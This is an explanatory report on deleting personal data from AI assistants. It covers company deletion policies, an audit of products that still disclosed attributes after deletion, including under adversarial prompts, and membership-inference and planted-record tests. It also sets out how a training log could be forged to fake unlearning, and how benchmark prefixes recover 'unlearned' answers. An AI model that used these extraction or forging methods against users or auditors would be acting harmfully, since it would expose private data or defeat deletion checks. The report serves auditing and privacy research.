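To remove something from ChatGPT's memory, a user may have to clear the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files in the Library and connected apps. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to reach all of these, and it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Microsoft says that turning off Copilot's memory does not delete what it has already saved.

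The companies' stated deletion periods mostly apply to copies on their servers, and the product should stop using the information sooner. Google aims to remove deleted data from view immediately and stop using it for personalisation. It then takes about two months to erase the data from its storage systems, often including up to a month when it can still recover data deleted by mistake.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and keeps these copies even when the user deletes the originals. But if Alice's message contains both her address and her door code, disconnecting it from her account doesn't make it harmless, and may make the copy harder to find when she asks for its removal. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* also makes exceptions to deletion for chats the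 company has already de-identified and separated from an account, and for data it must keep for security or legal reasons.

Anthropic is the most explicit about training. Its *How long do you store my data?* explains that the company won't use a deleted chat to train future models, but the chat stays in training runs already under way and in models that have finished training. If the user has allowed training, Anthropic may also keep de-identified data in its training systems for up to five years. If its safety systems flag a chat for breaking the rules, the company can keep the text for up to two years. Google and OpenAI let users opt out of training on future chats, but their help pages don't offer a way to remove a deleted chat from a finished model.

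### What remained after deletion

Jarin and colleagues waited 48 hours after deleting the chats and saved memories before questioning the products again. The table shows how often answers still disclosed the attribute they had asked about.

| Product | Direct questions, ordinary chats | Direct questions, pasted text | Adversarial prompts, ordinary chats | Adversarial prompts, pasted text | Mean |
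|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 28.3% | 6.4% | 9.9% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 17.8% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 1.9% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 7.9% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

For comparison, when the researchers deleted only the chats, ChatGPT's answers to direct questions disclosed 35.0% of attributes from ordinary chats and 45.5% from the pasted text. Deleting its saved memories as well therefore reduced disclosure but did not come close to ending it.

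The ranking of the products depends on how the results are averaged. The paper's mean gives the one kind of direct question as much weight as the three kinds of adversarial prompt combined. If all four kinds count equally, ChatGPT's mean falls to 13.0% and Replika's is the highest, at 15.3%.

Jarin and colleagues conclude that the deletion controls are unreliable because no product's disclosure fell to zero. But a product may also answer correctly after deletion because it is still processing the deletion, because the researchers didn't delete everything, or because the model guessed.

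### Delay or failure?

Two days is long enough to show that users can't count on quick deletion, but not that a company keeps the information permanently, especially since OpenAI allows itself 30 days to erase a chat. Asking again a few months later would have helped to distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion.

Gemini's option for deleting all memories was unavailable, so in the third and final setting the researchers again deleted only its chats, as they had in the second. In response to direct questions, Gemini disclosed 10.3% of attributes from ordinary chats in the second setting and none in the third. The earlier deletion may not yet have taken full effect when the researchers asked.

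Copilot's results are harder to explain. Deleting the saved memories barely changed how often direct questions revealed attributes from ordinary chats (24.8% before and 23.8% after), but the rate for attributes from the pasted text fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. The delete button may clear only the memories Copilot lists, since it listed none of the attributes from ordinary chats but 39.8% of those from the pasted text. However, this would not explain why most of the unlisted attributes that direct questions had revealed from the pasted text also disappeared. A slow or failed deletion in the accounts with ordinary chats would also fit the results.

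### What "delete all" covered

For ChatGPT, Jarin and colleagues deleted all chats and used the "Delete all" option under saved memories. They don't mention clearing the memory summary, which has a separate control called "Delete and turn off memory". OpenAI doesn't offer the summary to every account, so it may not have been present in the test. If it was, it could explain much of the disclosure, and the fault would lie partly in controls that keep a summary of the memories after a user deletes "all" of them.

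The Replika result is the weakest evidence on whether deletion works. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers cleared the Replika accounts, and Replika says users can't delete their entire message history without deleting the account. The accounts still existed when the researchers questioned the chatbot, so its answers may have come from old messages. Having to delete an account to clear its full history seriously limits users' control, but it is a different problem from a delete button that doesn't work.

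### How many answers were guesses?

To make guessing difficult, the researchers had a language model invent rare but plausible values and used an older model, GPT-2, to check that they were improbable. This works well for names and card numbers, but gender, citizenship and marital status have only a few likely values, which makes them easier to guess.

A product can also have information about a user that didn't come from a chat. Gemini, for example, always receives the user's general location, which it can get from the internet connection. In the audit, location was among the categories products disclosed most often after deletion, at 17.5% after ordinary chats and 15.0% after the pasted text. The category included country, state and exact address, and the paper doesn't report them separately.

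The usual way to measure guessing is to put the same questions to an account that never received the information, as *AfterDeleteBench* did with its agents. Jarin and colleagues report no such control. Since they had two invented people, they could roughly estimate the rate of guessing from their existing data by checking how often an account "revealed" the other person's attributes.

Some answers appear to have been invented, and invented answers will sometimes be correct by chance. After the pasted text was deleted, Gemini withheld the information in 83.2% of its answers and disclosed the correct attribute in under 5%. The remaining answers, roughly an eighth, could include wrong values as well as replies that confirmed having a memory without stating it.

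Without a control, Claude's lowest figures can't be distinguished from zero. A rate of 0.6% is about three answers in 500. The language model GPT-4.1 graded the answers and agreed with human graders 99% of the time, so grading errors alone could produce a figure of this size. Claude's 5.0% after the pasted text is harder to dismiss, but guesses could account for much of it.

Guessing is unlikely to explain what ChatGPT disclosed after ordinary chats, including that one of the invented people had ulcerative colitis, had been approved for an H-1B work visa and was estranged from their parents. Some information had very probably survived for at least two days, although the test can't show where. After the pasted text, ChatGPT mainly disclosed sexual orientation, relationship status, alcohol use and household details, which are easier to guess.

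The results also come from free accounts in the summer of 2026, and the products have changed since. Anthropic has moved users to a new memory system, and Microsoft released a new version of the Copilot app on 18 August. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their long-term memory features during the study, so the researchers had to leave them out.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can't inspect the companies' internal stores, backups or model weights. An audit through a website records only what a product retrieves and discloses. In the audit, products refused adversarial requests most often when these were for identifiers such as passport and card numbers. So although products disclosed few identifiers after deletion, this is weak evidence that the companies had erased them.

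An auditor who questions a product can't detect a backup that the product never reads. For example, a US court order required OpenAI to keep deleted chats in 2025, but questioning ChatGPT could not have revealed those copies. After deleting data, a user can request another export to look for entries they missed. Anthropic includes all memory data in its exports, but the user still has to trust the company to include everything.

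The audit also doesn't show whether the chats affected a model's weights. A company could have added the invented people's chats to a training set before the researchers deleted them, but a model trained on that data might not appear for months. Someone could later use a fresh account to ask a new model about the invented people. A correct detail that the model was unlikely to guess would suggest that it had trained on the chats, but a wrong answer would be little evidence that it hadn't.

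Outsiders can sometimes see copies of user data that have left the company, because other people receive them. Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails while its memory was on, then checked the emails for attributes that nobody had mentioned in the current session. Of the 83 attributes, 59 appeared in at least one email, including a home address and a mother's maiden name. Google tells users that deleting their Gemini activity doesn't delete data that other apps have received from Gemini, so these details would stay in the recipients' inboxes after the user cleared everything in the account.

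## What a test or certificate of forgetting can establish

An auditor who can only query a finished product can find evidence that a deletion failed, but can't confirm that it worked. Auditors with more access can use other checks, each supporting a different conclusion.

| Check | What it needs | What a good result supports | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent | Ordinary user access | The agent doesn't disclose the information when asked in these ways | Anything it withholds or fails to retrieve |
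| Comparing it with an agent that never saw the information | A twin with otherwise the same history | The information no longer affects the behaviour tested | Copies the agent doesn't read, and facts both agents can infer |
| Membership inference | The exact record, the model's probabilities and often extra models | The record left no trace that this attack can detect | Faint traces, other wordings and everything outside the weights |
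| Planted records | Marked data, added before training | The model no longer responds to the marks | Unmarked records and stored copies |
| Inspecting the store | Access to files, indexes and backups | The information is absent from the places searched | Overlooked paraphrases, the weights and copies elsewhere |
| Proving that a procedure ran | A training log, trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof | The company ran the stated procedure on the stated data | Anything the company left out of the statement |

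Questioning a model works better if the auditor repeats the question. *SoK* points out that a model may give an answer a high probability without stating it. If a model would reveal a door code in 10% of its answers, asking once will probably miss it, but 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of revealing it at least once.

Inspectors depend on what the software records. A pilot evaluation by Ding and colleagues gives examples of information about the control of stored data that current memory software doesn't expose. Xu and colleagues propose that a removal should pass only if little influence of the removed data remains on every known path, under every tested kind of access and at every time tested. Under this rule, a failed inspection rules out a pass, and a missing test leaves the claim of removal unsupported.

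### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they trained on, but they also give high probabilities to easy text, so the attacker needs to know what to expect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used LiRA, one of the strongest attacks:

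1. The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a collection of texts, so about half the models have seen any given text.
2. For one text, the attacker records every reference model's loss, which is lower when the model finds the text more probable.
3. This gives two sets of losses, one from models that trained on the text and one from models that didn't.
4. The attacker measures the target model's loss on the text and calculates which set it fits better.

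Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. They scored the attack by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unused one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Under typical training conditions, the attack scored below 0.7. Training a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the score from 0.62 to 0.74. They found no correlation between how easily the attack detected a text and how easily someone could extract it from the model, so a model can pass this test and still reveal a secret.

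Attacks on larger models do no better. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and the best averaged 0.68. Some higher scores in earlier work came from poorly matched texts. If the unused texts are all newer than the training data, for example, an attack can succeed by recognising recent topics. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods with no access to the model can beat published attacks on the same benchmarks. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the texts, scores shifted by up to 0.42.

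Fine-tuning on users' chats exposes them much more, because the dataset is small and training often goes through it several times. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare a fine-tuned model with the version before fine-tuning. They measure how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the correct token's probability, using only the places where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. The attack's score is the total rise divided by the total fall. The table shows the share of training texts the attack detected in a set of news articles, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

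| Model | All weights fine-tuned | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

These rates determine how much can be inferred from the attack's result. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a company retrained its Llama model without Alice's message or did nothing. If the attack doesn't detect the message, the chance that the company did nothing falls to 1% with full fine-tuning, but only to 45% with an adapter. A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one in the adapter case, raising the chance to 95%, and with full fine-tuning it raises the chance to 99%.

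A positive result is weaker evidence when the auditor tests many texts that probably weren't used in training. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that precision can drop substantially then. If one in 100 candidate texts was in the adapter's training data, only about 15% of the texts flagged at the Llama rates would have been in that data. The attack also requires the model's token probabilities, which a user of a commercial assistant may not be able to get.

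### Planted records

A user can make the test more sensitive by marking data in advance. Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, tested this with models that sort images or news articles into categories. For news, it works like this:

1. The user picks four secret words and a topic, inserts the words near the end of some articles, and labels those articles with the chosen topic.
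2. After the company has trained its model, the user submits new articles containing the words. The share that the model assigns to the chosen topic is p.
3. The user repeats this with four words that the model has never seen as a mark. This share is q, the rate to expect if the company deletes the data.
4. After asking for deletion, the user submits n marked articles and counts how many the model assigns to the chosen topic.

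The user accuses the company if the count reaches a threshold t. The chance of this is

Σ C(n, k) rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = t to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k articles from n. Setting r to q gives the false-alarm rate, and setting it to p gives the detection rate. Suppose q is 10%, p is 80% and the user submits five articles:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
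|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 32.8% |

With a threshold of three, the test would wrongly flag fewer than one honest company in 100 and catch 94% of those that ignored the request. With ten articles and a threshold of five, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.16% and the detection rate rises to 99.4%.

For Sommer and colleagues' news model, p was 95.6% and q was 26.5%. They calculate that, with 30 queries and a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, a company that ignored the request would escape detection less than once in 100 billion tests. On one set of handwritten characters, trying to remove the marks cut p from 95.6% to 66.6%, but a company that did this would still escape detection only about once in 20,000 tests.

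These odds apply only if the company can't tell who is asking and doesn't treat marked data differently. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) describes a dishonest provider that passes the test by retraining without using the marked records directly. The users in Sommer and colleagues' main results also marked half their data, and marking that much would make a personal assistant much less useful. The test covers only the model, so the company could still have the original articles on its servers.

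Random marks can also fail in agent memory because summaries often leave out random strings, as Chen and colleagues found. The summary may therefore still exist after a forget request even if the mark doesn't reappear. Alice could instead plant an ordinary false fact, such as that she owns a boat.

### The forging argument

A company might offer an auditor its model's weights as proof that it has removed a record. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this can't work, because training can produce the same weights with or without that record. Training changes a model in small steps, each based on the average effect of a batch of examples. If the examples were numbers and each step depended only on their average, a batch of 4 and 10 would lead to the same step as a batch of 6 and 8. If someone then asked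 the company to remove 10, it could claim that it had used 6 and 8, and leave the model unchanged.

A training log can't prove that a model was trained without a particular record, because the company can forge the log. The log lists the batch used at each step and the resulting weights, so an auditor can rerun a step and check that it produces the next saved weights, within rounding error. To forge it, the company replaces every batch that contained the record with one that has almost the same effect on the weights. Thudi and colleagues did this for single training steps of a small network that classifies handwritten digits, by sampling batches from the remaining data and keeping the closest match. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about a millionth. They conclude that auditors must check the procedure the company actually ran.

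Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, reply that careful auditors can detect existing forgeries. They reran honest training steps and found errors of around a hundred-millionth for the same type of network. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest one in standard 32-bit training. They also discuss a stricter proposal by Baluta and colleagues that auditors accept no error at all. An honest log can pass that test on the original hardware and software, but would fail it on a different graphics processor.

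Replacing a single record is easier to hide. Most of the unlearning software that Yuan and Yuan examined uses a 16-bit number format called bfloat16. In that format, replacing one example in a batch of 100 sometimes produced an error no larger than ordinary rounding error. The largest model in these tests had under 6 million weights, so the right error limit for a language model is unknown. A forger still has to replace the record at every step that used it, and the examples that the model predicted badly were the hardest to replace. A random door code would probably be hard to replace for this reason, at least early in training.

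A forged log shows only that other data could have produced the same weights, not that it was likely to. It therefore can't support the objection that Alice has lost nothing because the weights would have been the same without her data. Certified removal does compare these probabilities, but Thudi and colleagues add that someone still has to verify that the company ran the certified method.

### Problems with unlearning benchmarks

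Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Position* that 82% of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 relied on separate questions about deleted and retained material, as TOFU does. They made small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks, such as adding questions that depended on both deleted and retained information. Some models then produced information they had supposedly unlearned, while others lost far more retained knowledge than the original benchmark had shown. Benchmarks also often lack hidden questions, so developers can tune a method to the test.

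Tests can also make unlearning look worse than it is. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned a model released before TOFU on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other invented authors, whom it had never encountered. A similar rise after unlearning therefore doesn't prove that the old knowledge survived. This objection applies less to Yoon and colleagues' experiment, in which models produced the deleted authors' full names, because a full name is much harder to guess than the right answer out of four.

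An attacker's prompt can supply answers too. In one earlier attack, a 100-token prefix raised an unlearned model's score on a biology test to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a prefix can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 needed to encode that many correct answers. To test this, they overtrained a small Llama model on the biology questions and used it to find a prefix. That prefix raised the score of the ordinary model, which had not had the extra training, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

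The answer format also affected the results. After an attack of this kind, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the researchers took its most probable answer letter as its answer, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. In a memorization test, NPO reduced recall in one format and increased it in another.

Average scores can hide records that a method failed to remove. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) reports that unlearning methods without a guarantee fail against a version of LiRA adapted to individual records. Some records became easier to detect again because the method kept going after it had removed their influence. Yu and colleagues suggest that differences in training order explain part of the inconsistency between evaluations.

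### Receipts and cryptographic proofs

A deletion receipt is a signed statement that might list which records a company deleted and when. Signing one takes almost no computing. The signature shows who issued the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true, so the user still has to trust the company. If the user's agent sent a door code to a courier, the courier's signed reply wouldn't prove deletion either.

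A badly designed receipt can reveal the code. Suppose it identifies Alice's message by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Someone who guesses the wording can hash the sentence with each of the 100,000 possible five-digit codes and see which hash matches the receipt. Adding a long random number to the message before hashing it prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a record of which program ran. The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and still needs to know that the program received every relevant copy.

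A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. For unlearning, the company would first publish cryptographic commitments, which fix the training data and weights while keeping them secret. It would then prove that the new weights came from running the stated procedure without the deleted records. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes such a system, with defences against two published ways of forging batches. The auditor can rely on the cryptography instead of the company's word, but the proof covers only the data and model in the commitments. The company could still have kept the old model, or trained on a summary of Alice's message that it didn't list as hers.

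These methods require a lot of storage and computation for large models. At 16 bits per weight, one copy of an 8-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes, so a log that saves a copy at each of 1,000 training steps takes 16 terabytes. An auditor who checks every step has to repeat the whole training run. Generating a zero-knowledge proof takes far more computation than the training steps it covers. For an adapter with 20 million weights, the same log would take 40 gigabytes, but rerunning the steps would still require the full model.

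### When deletion reveals the deleted record

Even a perfect deletion can expose a record to someone who sees the system before and after. When a developer removes 11 from a model that averages 4, 6 and 11, the result falls from 7 to 5. Anyone who knows both results and the number of records can recover the deleted value by calculating 3 × 7 − 2 × 5 = 11. The retrain standard doesn't limit what someone can learn by comparing the new model with the old one.

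A snooper with last week's and this week's copies of Alice's text profile can see which line has disappeared and guess that she considered it sensitive. With copies of a language model from before and after unlearning, the snooper could take a list of possible secrets and look for the one whose probability fell most. Ilić and colleagues' attack compares two versions of a model in a similar way, but they tested it on fine-tuning, not unlearning.

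Deleting several records together makes the comparison less informative. If the company removes both 6 and 11 from the average, the snooper can calculate only their sum, 17. Training with differential privacy also helps. Certified removal alone doesn't offer this protection, since the original model may have depended heavily on the record. A company can also destroy its old versions, but it can't recall weights it has published or a backup that someone has stolen.

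## What deletion costs in useful behaviour, and designs that lower the cost

An agent that deletes what it learned from someone may become worse at its work. How much worse depends mainly on where the agent stored what it learned and whether it can relearn it from another source.

### What agents lose when text disappears

*Is this machine playing?* gives the most precise measurements. Erasing one agent's notes on making extra blocks cut its average tower count from six to two and left its other scores unchanged. The agents' simulated island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two five-block towers, so the agent lost about what the technique had added. Of 13 agents with no experience of the island, 11 also built no more than two towers, so on this goal the edited agent came close to behaving as if it had never had the notes.

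Two other erasures had less predictable effects. One agent had discovered that a block flies much higher if thrown in mid-jump. Without its notes on this, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the island's highest point. But in a separate task it got more objects up there, apparently because it went back to placing them, which was slower but more reliable. Another agent had wrongly concluded that it should build towers by throwing blocks, and erasing this belief made its towers taller. The researchers picked these agents for the test and compared only five one-hour runs per goal, so the results show that deletion from text can be this selective but don't establish that it usually is.

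Working agents also depend on a long history of commands and results. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, deleted parts of this history while two coding agents tried to fix 100 real software problems. They did this to save space and money, not to protect anyone. The table shows how many problems the agents solved when the researchers replaced each of a random share of tool outputs, such as file contents, with a short note. Figures in brackets give the change in the length of a typical run.

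| Agent and timing of deletion | Nothing deleted | A quarter deleted | Half deleted | Three quarters deleted | All deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-agent, after two turns | 72.6 | 72 (+3%) | 73 (+21%) | 70 (+14%) | 69 (+19%) |
| Mini-SWE-agent, at once | 72.6 | 75 (+25%) | 72 (+86%) | 56 (+211%) | 14 (+476%) |
| Trae agent, after two turns | 74.6 | 74 (+3%) | 72 (+19%) | 70 (+36%) | 70 (+73%) |
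| Trae agent, at once | 74.6 | 73 (+29%) | 73 (+111%) | 66 (+350%) | 0 (reached the limit) |

With immediate deletion, the agent never saw the deleted outputs. When deletion was delayed by two turns, the agent had time to use them and solved nearly as many problems as it did without deletion, though it took longer. The full study also deleted the model's written reasoning, alone or together with the outputs. Delayed deletion significantly reduced the number of problems solved in 5 of 42 tests, and immediate deletion did so in 19 of 42. The largest drop with delayed deletion came from deleting all the older reasoning and outputs, after which one agent solved 14 fewer problems and the other 32 fewer.

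The agents coped partly by rereading files, returning to deleted outputs 1.5 to 5 times as often as to outputs they still had. An agent should not be able to do this after a forget request, so the small losses with delayed deletion probably understate what it would lose if it needed the deleted material. Rereading also undoes the deletion if the agent can still access the source.

Deleting fragments of outputs reduced performance more than deleting whole outputs. When the researchers immediately removed a random half of the tokens in every output, Trae agent solved 29 problems, compared with 73 when they removed half of the outputs whole. Based on its logs, the agent appears to have sometimes mistaken the gaps for damaged files and tried to repair them. This gives operators a reason to remove complete passages and mark where they were, although the agent could then tell that something is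 missing, which an agent that had never seen the passage would not know.

### Who asks for deletion

Researchers often test unlearning by removing a random sample of the training data. Real requests are unlikely to be random. For example, everyone who used the same courier might ask for deletion after a leak, and the agent could then lose most of what it knew about that courier. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, study how much the choice of data can matter. They describe requesters in two ways:

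- Adaptive requesters see how the model changes after each deletion before choosing the next one. Nonadaptive requesters settle the whole list at the start.
- Collective requesters can act on knowledge of the entire training set. Individual requesters each decide from their own data and what the model reveals.

The worst-case analysis assumes that the requesters want to make the model as inaccurate as they can. In the simplest example, a model learns one fact about each of two groups, which come up equally often. It forgets a fact only when every example from that group is deleted. The requesters can delete as many examples as a group contains on average, so each group has about a 50% chance of being small enough to delete completely.

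Individual requesters have to guess which group is smaller, and they succeed half the time. Collective requesters can see which group is smaller, so they fail only if both groups are too large, and they succeed 75% of the time. After a success, the model guesses the answers to half of all questions and gets a quarter of all questions wrong. The expected error is 12.5% (0.5 × 25%) with individual requesters and 18.75% (0.75 × 25%) with collective ones, or 1.5 times as high. In another example, seeing the model between deletions increased the damage done by individual requesters by about 6%. Seeing the model gives collective requesters no extra power if the company retrains from scratch each time, because they already know everything they need.

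Cianfarani and Cohen deleted 9,000 of the 25,000 pictures used to train an image classifier. After random deletions and retraining, its accuracy was 83.2%. When they started with the pictures they estimated contributed most to accuracy, it was 81.6% if they made the estimate only at the start, and 62.7% if they updated it as the deletions proceeded. Accuracy fell much less with SCRUB, an approximate unlearning method, but this may partly be because SCRUB left more of the deleted pictures' influence in place.

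People who delete their data for privacy have no reason to choose the examples whose deletion does the most damage, and the paper has no data on real requests. Its results are best read as a warning that a method tested on random deletions could perform much worse when related people delete their data at the same time.

### Training in separate shards

A company can prepare for deletion by limiting how much of a model each person's data can affect. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed the best-known way to do this, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training:

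1. The company divides the training data at random into separate parts, called shards.
2. It trains one model on each shard, and the models exchange nothing during training.
3. Within a shard, it adds the data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
4. To answer a question, it combines the models' answers by a vote or an average.

When someone asks for deletion, the company restores the affected model from the copy saved before it was trained on the slice containing that person's data, then retrains from there without that data. The other models were not trained on the data, so they stay as they are. With 20 shards, one request requires retraining one model on at most 5% of the data.

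Many requests at once are a different matter. If there are S shards and K random requests, each shard has a probability of (1 − 1/S)ᴷ of escaping all of them. The expected share of shards that the company has to retrain is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ

For 20 shards, this gives:

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

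A company that collects 100 requests and handles them together does almost as much work as if it had no shards. Handling them one by one takes about five full training runs (100 × 5%), compared with 100 without shards. Sharding is therefore most useful to a company that has to delete quickly. A company that waits until the end of the month allowed by the GDPR gains little from it, unless it receives few requests. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the advantage disappeared once the number of requests passed about three times the number of shards.

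Their calculation assumes that each person contributed one example. An agent's user may have contributed hundreds of messages, and if these are scattered at random, a request to delete them all can affect every shard. Keeping each user's messages in one shard avoids this. The company could also group users who are likely to ask for deletion. In a simulation with users in three countries, this reduced the expected retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that grouping users this way could also make the model less fair, because people disadvantaged by a model may be more likely to withdraw their data.

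Sharding mainly reduces accuracy, since each model learns from less data. Using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by over five percentage points even on simple tasks. On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories of pictures, the correct category was in the top five guesses about 16 points less often with voting and 12 points less often with averaging. The loss was smaller when every shard started from a model already trained on public pictures. With ten shards and a new task of 100 categories, accuracy then fell by about four points. Of these tests, this one is the most similar to training an agent, which usually starts from a finished language model and learns comparatively little from its users.

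*SoK* describes later methods that retrain adapters instead of whole models, which makes sharding more practical for large language models. Twenty adapters with 20 million weights each add up to only 5% of the size of an 8-billion-weight model, although combining their predictions could mean running the model up to 20 times for every token. Another variant, *IDSISA* (2026), places similar examples in the same shard and retrains using distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. None of these methods make it easier to delete data that the underlying language model learned in its original training, unless the company sharded that training too. The accuracy losses above are for classifiers, so they are a weak guide to how well a sharded language model would write or plan.

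Cianfarani and Cohen cite work by Gupta and colleagues showing that the guarantee fails against adaptive requesters, who choose what to delete after seeing the updated models. The remaining data can then depend on how the company happened to divide the shards, which would not be true if the company started afresh.

### One adapter per user

Giving each user a separate adapter is the extreme form of sharding. When Alice closes her account, the company deletes her adapter and nobody else's agent changes. An adapter with 20 million weights takes about 40 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, so adapters for a million users would take about 40 terabytes, which a large company can afford to store.

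Deleting one message without discarding the whole adapter is harder. The company can save a copy of the adapter each week, as SISA does before each slice, and retrain from the last copy saved before the message. A year of weekly copies would take about 2 gigabytes. Removing last week's mistake would be quick, but removing something from January in December would mean repeating most of the year's training. The old copies may also contain data the user later wants deleted.

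Isolation also keeps other users from benefiting from what Alice taught her agent. If she spends an afternoon teaching it to use an awkward booking site, the next user has to teach their own agent from scratch. The loss depends on how much users' work has in common, and there is little evidence on this.

Like O³, *MLUBench* (2026) instead leaves the base model unchanged and switches on an adapter to suppress the answers covered by a forget request. This protects the model's other abilities, but anyone who runs the base model without the adapter can still retrieve the information. The paper suggests that one adapter can serve several requests, but calls handling a million requests an open problem. Storing what Alice taught the agent in an adapter avoids both problems, because deleting that adapter removes the information.

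### Keeping personal facts out of the weights

A company can avoid training on personal data. The model then supplies general abilities, such as language and planning, while a separate store holds what the agent knows about each user. The company can delete Alice's door code from that store as a line of text, without changing any weights. The company still has to find summaries and other copies of the code. If it uses the broad lineage rule, deleting a few messages can also delete many harmless memories.

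The island experiment shows how much an agent can learn by keeping notes. After 30 hours, agents with the same weights but different notes put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, compared with 3.5 for agents without experience. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the 13 beginners. But how much the notes help depends on the agent's judgement about what to write. One agent never recorded how to jump onto platforms, and it never reached one, even in the later tests. Two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any beginner's, and a false belief in its notes caused at least one weak builder's poor result.

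The experiment did not include an agent that trained its weights on the same 30 hours, so it can't show how much better or worse training would have worked. Notes also take up space in the context window and are useful only if the agent retrieves them at the right time. A company that never trains on its users' conversations gives up whatever its shared model could have learned from them.

### Expiry rules

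With an expiry rule, the agent deletes information at a set time, so nobody has to remember to ask. This works well for a courier's delivery window or a one-time password, but poorly for an allergy, which the agent may need to know about years later.

An expiry rule also has to cover derived memory. Suppose Alice's code expires after 30 days, and on day 29 the agent writes a summary that includes it. If the summary gets its own 30 days, the code stays in memory until day 59, and another summary could extend that further. A derived memory should therefore expire no later than the first of its sources to expire, unless the agent rewrites it without the expired part.

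*Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a memory system with time limits for different kinds of information, a sensitivity score for each memory, and erasure that extends to derived memories. The experiments test only what to delete when the store reaches a fixed limit of between 2,000 and 32,000 tokens. Simulated agents took part in activities such as social gatherings and group projects. In the next table, "privacy" is the share of risky occasions on which the agent avoided a violation, such as disclosing sensitive information or keeping it too long.

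| What the agent deletes first | Overall score | Coherence | Goals completed | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random memories | 0.635 | 0.667 | 7.8% | 72.2% |
| The oldest | 0.602 | 0.529 | 6.1% | 75.2% |
| The least important for their size | 0.601 | 0.604 | 7.1% | 73.7% |
| The least recently used | 0.590 | 0.501 | 5.8% | 78.0% |
| A hybrid of age, summaries and importance | 0.589 | 0.590 | 6.9% | 76.8% |

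The paper's abstract gives the hybrid rule the best overall score, about 0.911, but its results table puts that rule last and random deletion first. The differences in privacy between the rules are small enough to be due to chance, and the agents completed fewer than 8% of their goals under every rule. The overall score also rewards rules that use fewer resources, and an agent can get full marks for remembering people by rarely mentioning them. These results are therefore poor evidence for any rule. They also don't measure what an agent loses when information expires on a fixed date, whether or not the memory store is full.

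### A skill learned from one person's data

All these designs depend on the company knowing which information belongs to whom, which is hardest to decide for general skills. Suppose the shop owner's agent has learned to recognise false claims by studying three years of his refund records. Its skill file contains no customer names and would work in any shop. If he then closes his account and asks the company to delete his data, the company must decide whether agents in other shops that use the skill should lose it.

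The company can argue that the skill is general knowledge about fraud. If nobody can link it to him or his customers, data protection law probably doesn't cover it. Removing it would harm other shops, which did nothing wrong, and would do little for his privacy. Similarly, an employee who changes jobs has to leave the customer files behind but may keep the experience. The company can add that the agent might have learned the same thing from other shops' records. In Cianfarani and Cohen's simple model, deleting one person's examples changes nothing as long as the same lesson can be learned from someone else's, so even retraining from scratch would leave the skill in place.

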